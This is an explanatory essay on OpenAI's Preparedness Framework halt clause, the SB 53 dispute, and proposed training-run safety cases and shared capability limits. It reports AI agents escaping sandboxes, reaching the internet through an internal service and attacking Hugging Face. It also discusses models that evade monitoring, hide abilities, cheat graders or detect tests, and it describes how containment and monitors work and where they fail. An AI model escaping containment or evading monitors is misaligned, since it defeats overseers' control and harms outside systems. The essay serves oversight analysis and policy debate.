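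Release would have been harder still, because the beta allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored Medium or below. The version of Astra available through the Daybreak Blue programme completed 76.9 percent of requests for help with simulated attacks on systems, while the standard version completed 7.4 percent. The Daybreak Blue version would have been unlikely to score Medium on a test, so to release it OpenAI would have had to count its vetting of users as a mitigation, which the beta permitted in principle.

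### California's law and the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Version 2 is a voluntary policy, but since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish their own frameworks for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The law defines such risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on how serious a violation is and how long it lasts.

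SB 53 lets a company choose what to promise and change its plan later. Johnston described the law as requiring little more than that a company adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. A vague promise is therefore safer for the company than an exact one, and the first public dispute over the law centered on vague wording.

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Version 2 requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses such a model at large scale internally. They should prevent the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place.

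OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity abilities with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the model's system card. A spokesperson said the company was confident it was complying with SB 53.

Both sides can find support in version 2. Its table of thresholds lists the safeguards against misalignment without any condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk that a model might get past OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI in effect applied that condition to the duty to have the safeguards. That reading is possible because the column of duties is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and a safeguard against a risk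 is unnecessary if the risk is absent. But anyone reading the duty alone would conclude that it covered every High model that OpenAI used widely.

Calvin, who had also read the documents, said that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me" and objected that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor changed the plan before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment.

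The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. In July, Johnston raised the complaint again in Fortune's article, arguing that the models that attacked Hugging Face had worked independently for days and therefore clearly had the autonomy that OpenAI said was missing in February.

The February dispute matters here because the halt clause is vaguer than the wording at issue then. OpenAI did not define "further development", "specified" or "Critical standard". If a regulator accused OpenAI of failing to halt, the company could offer a reading of each term that fits what it did in August. In February, it handled such a gap by choosing the less demanding reading and explaining it in a system card, without first revising the framework.

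### The framework that California law covers

A regulator would first have to establish that SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers the Preparedness Framework. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI names that document as its "Frontier AI Framework" under the law. It describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements". In the February dispute, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding, and OpenAI's reported reply addressed what the wording meant, not whether the law covered it.

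Where version 2 requires a halt, the Frontier Governance Framework lets OpenAI continue if it writes down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what might make that judgment wrong. This leaves a written record, which version 2's halt clause does not.

The document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model will get around human oversight. Astra was unreleased from 7 August until 3 September, the whole period in which the halt was in question, so California could have examined OpenAI's conduct then mostly under the loss-of-control category. A model reaches the second of that category's three tiers if it can do expert work over long, complex tasks and reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its reasoning. Astra's test results are relevant to that description, but OpenAI calls most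 of these tiers exploratory, and they don't require a halt either.

OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, but this is a weak argument for applying the law to the halt clause as long as OpenAI plainly names only one of them as its legal framework. The ban on misleading statements might be a better basis for enforcement. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release under the Preparedness Framework, and it might have violated the ban if it knew this was false. Its four posts make no similar claim about the halt, so they contain no statement about it that anyone could prove false.

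In the European Union, the Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of a fuller safety and security framework, so European regulators may be able to see commitments that the public cannot.

### California's lawsuit and other routes to enforcement

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but the suit is about the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. California could prove that without showing that OpenAI broke the Preparedness Framework. The framework might still be useful as evidence, because OpenAI wrote in it, more than a year before the break-in, that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

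The halt clause would matter in such a case only if the state argued that the July models were already Critical, as Calvin and Johnston suspected. OpenAI's handling of Astra came after the break-in, so it could not have caused it.

Employees are better placed than any regulator to find out whether OpenAI kept to the clause. Version 2 allows them to request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on capability levels and safeguards, excluding highly sensitive details. If they report a violation and OpenAI substantiates it, the company promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action". It does not promise to publish its findings, and if it had failed to halt development when the clause required it, OpenAI itself would decide what correction was proportional.

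## What OpenAI has proposed since Astra: evidence before each training run and limits shared between companies

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after warning that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It has since published guidelines that would require staff to justify each major training run in advance, whatever level the model had reached. It has also proposed capability limits that all the leading companies would share.

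### The rewrite announced in August

OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had only imagined when drafting it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* added that most of the document dated from 2023. That fairly describes its basic structure, but the halt clause was only 16 months old.

Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at the time that the company had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that starts from a capability rating has this weakness, because a model that OpenAI underrates gets weaker safeguards. In August, OpenAI described changes that partly address this problem. It was adding alignment and security safeguards earlier in development and raising them when it scaled up post-training.

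It is unclear whether OpenAI had published the new version by early December 2026, and therefore whether the halt clause still reads as it did in April 2025. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. Its system card for GPT-6.2, published in November, still used version 2's three tracked categories. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, before the break-in. In it, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

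### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes such arguments as structured and defensible. A test score can be part of the evidence, but the developer must also explain why the evidence as a whole makes the risk acceptable.

A developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot reach the internet during a training run. It could support this claim with the design of the network, the results of simulated attacks and records of what the monitors catch. If a tester later found a way for the model to reach the internet, the developer would have to reconsider every conclusion that relied on the claim.

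OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before "continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company set a lower standard for this documentation than for a full safety case, which it called "an aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. It called its detailed advice initial guidelines and expected to change them.

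Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report, gives the details. The documents would cover three parts of a run:

- **Alignment training:** Staff and automated tools check the training data and the graders that reward the model. AI agents look for faulty tasks that would let it score well by cheating. Staff also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
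- **Containment:** OpenAI hardens both the sandbox and the research systems that host it, and keeps testing them with simulated attacks. It stores records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** Monitors must reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour. Staff have a set time to acknowledge a priority alert, after which the run pauses automatically.

Once the team has written its safety case, a colleague writes a "dissent report" to point out any flaws in the argument and give an independent view of the risk. The team must reply, and the case then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

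| Question | Version 2's halt clause | September 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| When does the duty apply? | When a model reaches Critical | Whenever OpenAI starts or continues a frontier RL run |
| What must OpenAI have first? | Specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | A documented case for the run's safety, a dissent report and the team's reply |
| Who can stop the work? | Leadership, or the board by overruling it | Any one of the senior reviewers |
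| What stops work already under way? | The model reaches Critical and no standard exists | Nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, or someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety case |
| What is its status? | Published policy | Guidelines that OpenAI was still introducing |

These guidelines would fix one of the halt clause's main weaknesses, which is that it doesn't require another halt if the specified safeguards turn out to be weak. Under the guidelines, a newly discovered security hole could pause every run that depended on the affected safety case, much as a new jailbreak could stop development under the beta.

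The vetoes in the guidelines would also let the head of safety alone stop a run, whereas Version 2 lets leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group. Zvi had asked for a similar veto in 2025, although he wanted the board and the Preparedness team to have vetoes too. Bu lists only OpenAI executives as reviewers and does not say whether the chief executive could overrule them. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, access to the safety cases, and give auditors enough access to check the claims.

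OpenAI would also hold the senior leader of each training run directly responsible for its safety case and count this in performance reviews. After a serious incident, it would publish its findings and the changes it had made, and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents, so prompt notification will depend on better detection.

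As OpenAI worded it, the requirement applies to RL runs. It does not clearly cover pretraining, the earlier and usually very large stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also sets no maximum level of risk, so the reviewers would have to judge what was acceptable, much as leadership judges under version 2 whether safeguards "sufficiently" minimize risk.

There is also some doubt about whether the method suits AI. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argues that applying safety engineering to advanced AI soon raises unsolved scientific problems. An engineer first draws a boundary around the system that includes everything the designer is responsible for. The safety case misses some risks if the boundary is too small, but if it is too large, the designer has to answer for risks that nobody on the project can control. The engineer then usually argues that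 the system is safe under particular conditions and when used as intended.

The July break-in shows how hard this could be for a training run. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal software service, so a safety case that covered only the sandbox would have missed their route. They also went outside the conditions OpenAI had planned for. Safety cases usually assume that a system will be used as intended, so OpenAI would have to add malicious use, one of the main reasons for having a Critical level.

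Even so, a weak safety case may be better than none. A dissenting colleague would probably have asked why nobody was monitoring the July test, or what else the sandbox could connect to, and neither question requires a complete theory of how AI agents behave.

### The November account of current practice

On 18 November, the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* the safeguards it uses during research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, it contains models in sandboxes. Before and during internal deployment, it tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour. For external deployment, it adds protections against large-scale misuse and misalignment.

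The most concrete commitments concern research. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains models in environments with no internet connection. If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. Staff can also order a research workload to stop, and the model will stop producing output within 35 seconds.

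The automatic stop is probably more valuable than the 35-second stop. OpenAI's August targets allowed up to an hour for raising and checking an alert, so most of the delay would come before anyone gave the order. An automatic stop avoids that delay, but only if the monitors detect the connection. They would have to detect indirect routes like the one the agents found in July, as well as obvious attempts to open a website.

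Both kinds of stop are much narrower than the halt clause. They end one piece of work when something goes wrong, and OpenAI can restart it after fixing the problem. They also apply at any capability level, so they could protect against a model that OpenAI had wrongly rated High.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported the decision on 28 September, the same day OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

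That bar was probably not the Critical level, because Version 2 allows OpenAI to release a Critical model with good enough safeguards, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating 25 days earlier. A problem with GPT-6.1's safeguards or behaviour would fit the explanation better, though it is unclear which test the model failed. The decision also applied to release, not development. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

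Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. This pause sounds broader than the partial one on Astra in August. Like the two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in, it followed an incident, not a new capability rating. It is unclear whether the escape was connected to the decision on GPT-6.1.

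### Why a company may not want to halt alone

OpenAI later said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". This competitive disadvantage is the main argument against relying on each company to stop by itself. Suppose two companies have similar models, and one halts for three months because it cannot yet protect its model. The other keeps going, wins customers, earns more money to spend on research and may build the next dangerous model first. If it also has weaker safeguards, the halt could make the world less safe.

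The argument is strongest for dangers that any company's model could create. If criminals can get help with cyberattacks from a rival's model, a halt at OpenAI will prevent few attacks. The argument is much weaker for dangers specific to one company. When OpenAI's own agents are escaping from its sandboxes, a halt at OpenAI reduces that risk whatever its rivals do.

How much a halt would hurt a company is also uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November despite its pauses, but those pauses were short or partial. A halt that lasted until researchers knew how to contain a Critical model could be far longer, and a company would find it much harder to bear alone.

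Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, once had a stricter condition for halting than OpenAI's, but it removed its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of dated safety goals. One goal, set on 19 February 2026 and listed in the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks by January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and it finished nearly three months early. Such goals can produce real safety work, but the text of this one did not require a pause if Anthropic missed it.

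OpenAI still had a promise to halt development after Anthropic, its main rival, gave up its own. OpenAI's promise was easy to keep because the company could satisfy it by specifying a standard. A rule that requires working safeguards is much harder to keep under competition. Version 2 addresses this by letting OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a rival is less careful. By late 2026, OpenAI was instead proposing that it and its rivals follow the same limits.

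In *Our principles*, OpenAI also says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that the leading companies jointly pace development, with government measures to change their incentives and help monitor them. OpenAI promised concrete proposals for pacing "soon".

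### Shared limits and a shared measure

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a starting point in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the leading companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. As Constantin summarises the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

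OpenAI wants companies to compare their models' perplexity to judge how far the models have advanced. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better predictions. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the piece that actually comes next. The average of −log *p* is the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If that probability rose to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4.

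In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI techniques mostly use intelligence from one source, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If so, progress in prediction is a good guide to progress in general. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, while acknowledging that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi (2026) thanked OpenAI for accepting that downside and called perplexity a good candidate for such a measure. A perplexity score is harder to reinterpret after the fact than the Critical definitions, which depend on words such as "hardened" and "superhuman". But companies would need to test their models on the same text, make sure none of the models had trained on it, and use the same units.

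Perplexity would also miss much of what made Astra Critical. OpenAI proposes to measure it on the base model, before RL teaches the model to carry out long tasks. Astra used research tools and up to 64 copies of itself working together to break into a hardened browser, and improving those parts might not change a score for predicting text at all. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at hacking, so the measure would need to be combined with other tests, as OpenAI proposes.

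### Limits without numbers

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He was commenting on OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, in a piece with the same title (Downes, 2026).

A company that had to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before proceeding would face a stricter test than version 2's halt clause, which only requires OpenAI to specify them. But nothing triggers the stricter test yet. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until companies settle these points, each can support the principle while continuing to train models.

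*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) separates the choice of threshold from the decision about whether people can monitor a model well enough for development to continue. Reviewers could use a perplexity score to decide when to look more closely, but they would still have to make that second decision themselves. This may soon be a practical problem, since OpenAI has already found Astra harder to monitor than Sol.

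How quickly the limit rises also depends on what OpenAI means by growing human abilities. It would probably rise slowly if the growth came from better education or medicine. But if people count as more capable because they have better AI assistants, each new model could help justify a higher limit for the next one.

Companies might reasonably want to agree on the details, since a threshold chosen by OpenAI could favour OpenAI. But waiting for an agreement postpones the commitment and gives any company that dislikes the result a reason to delay. In the meantime, OpenAI could set a provisional threshold for itself. It already publishes its perplexity scores, so outsiders could see when it reached that threshold.
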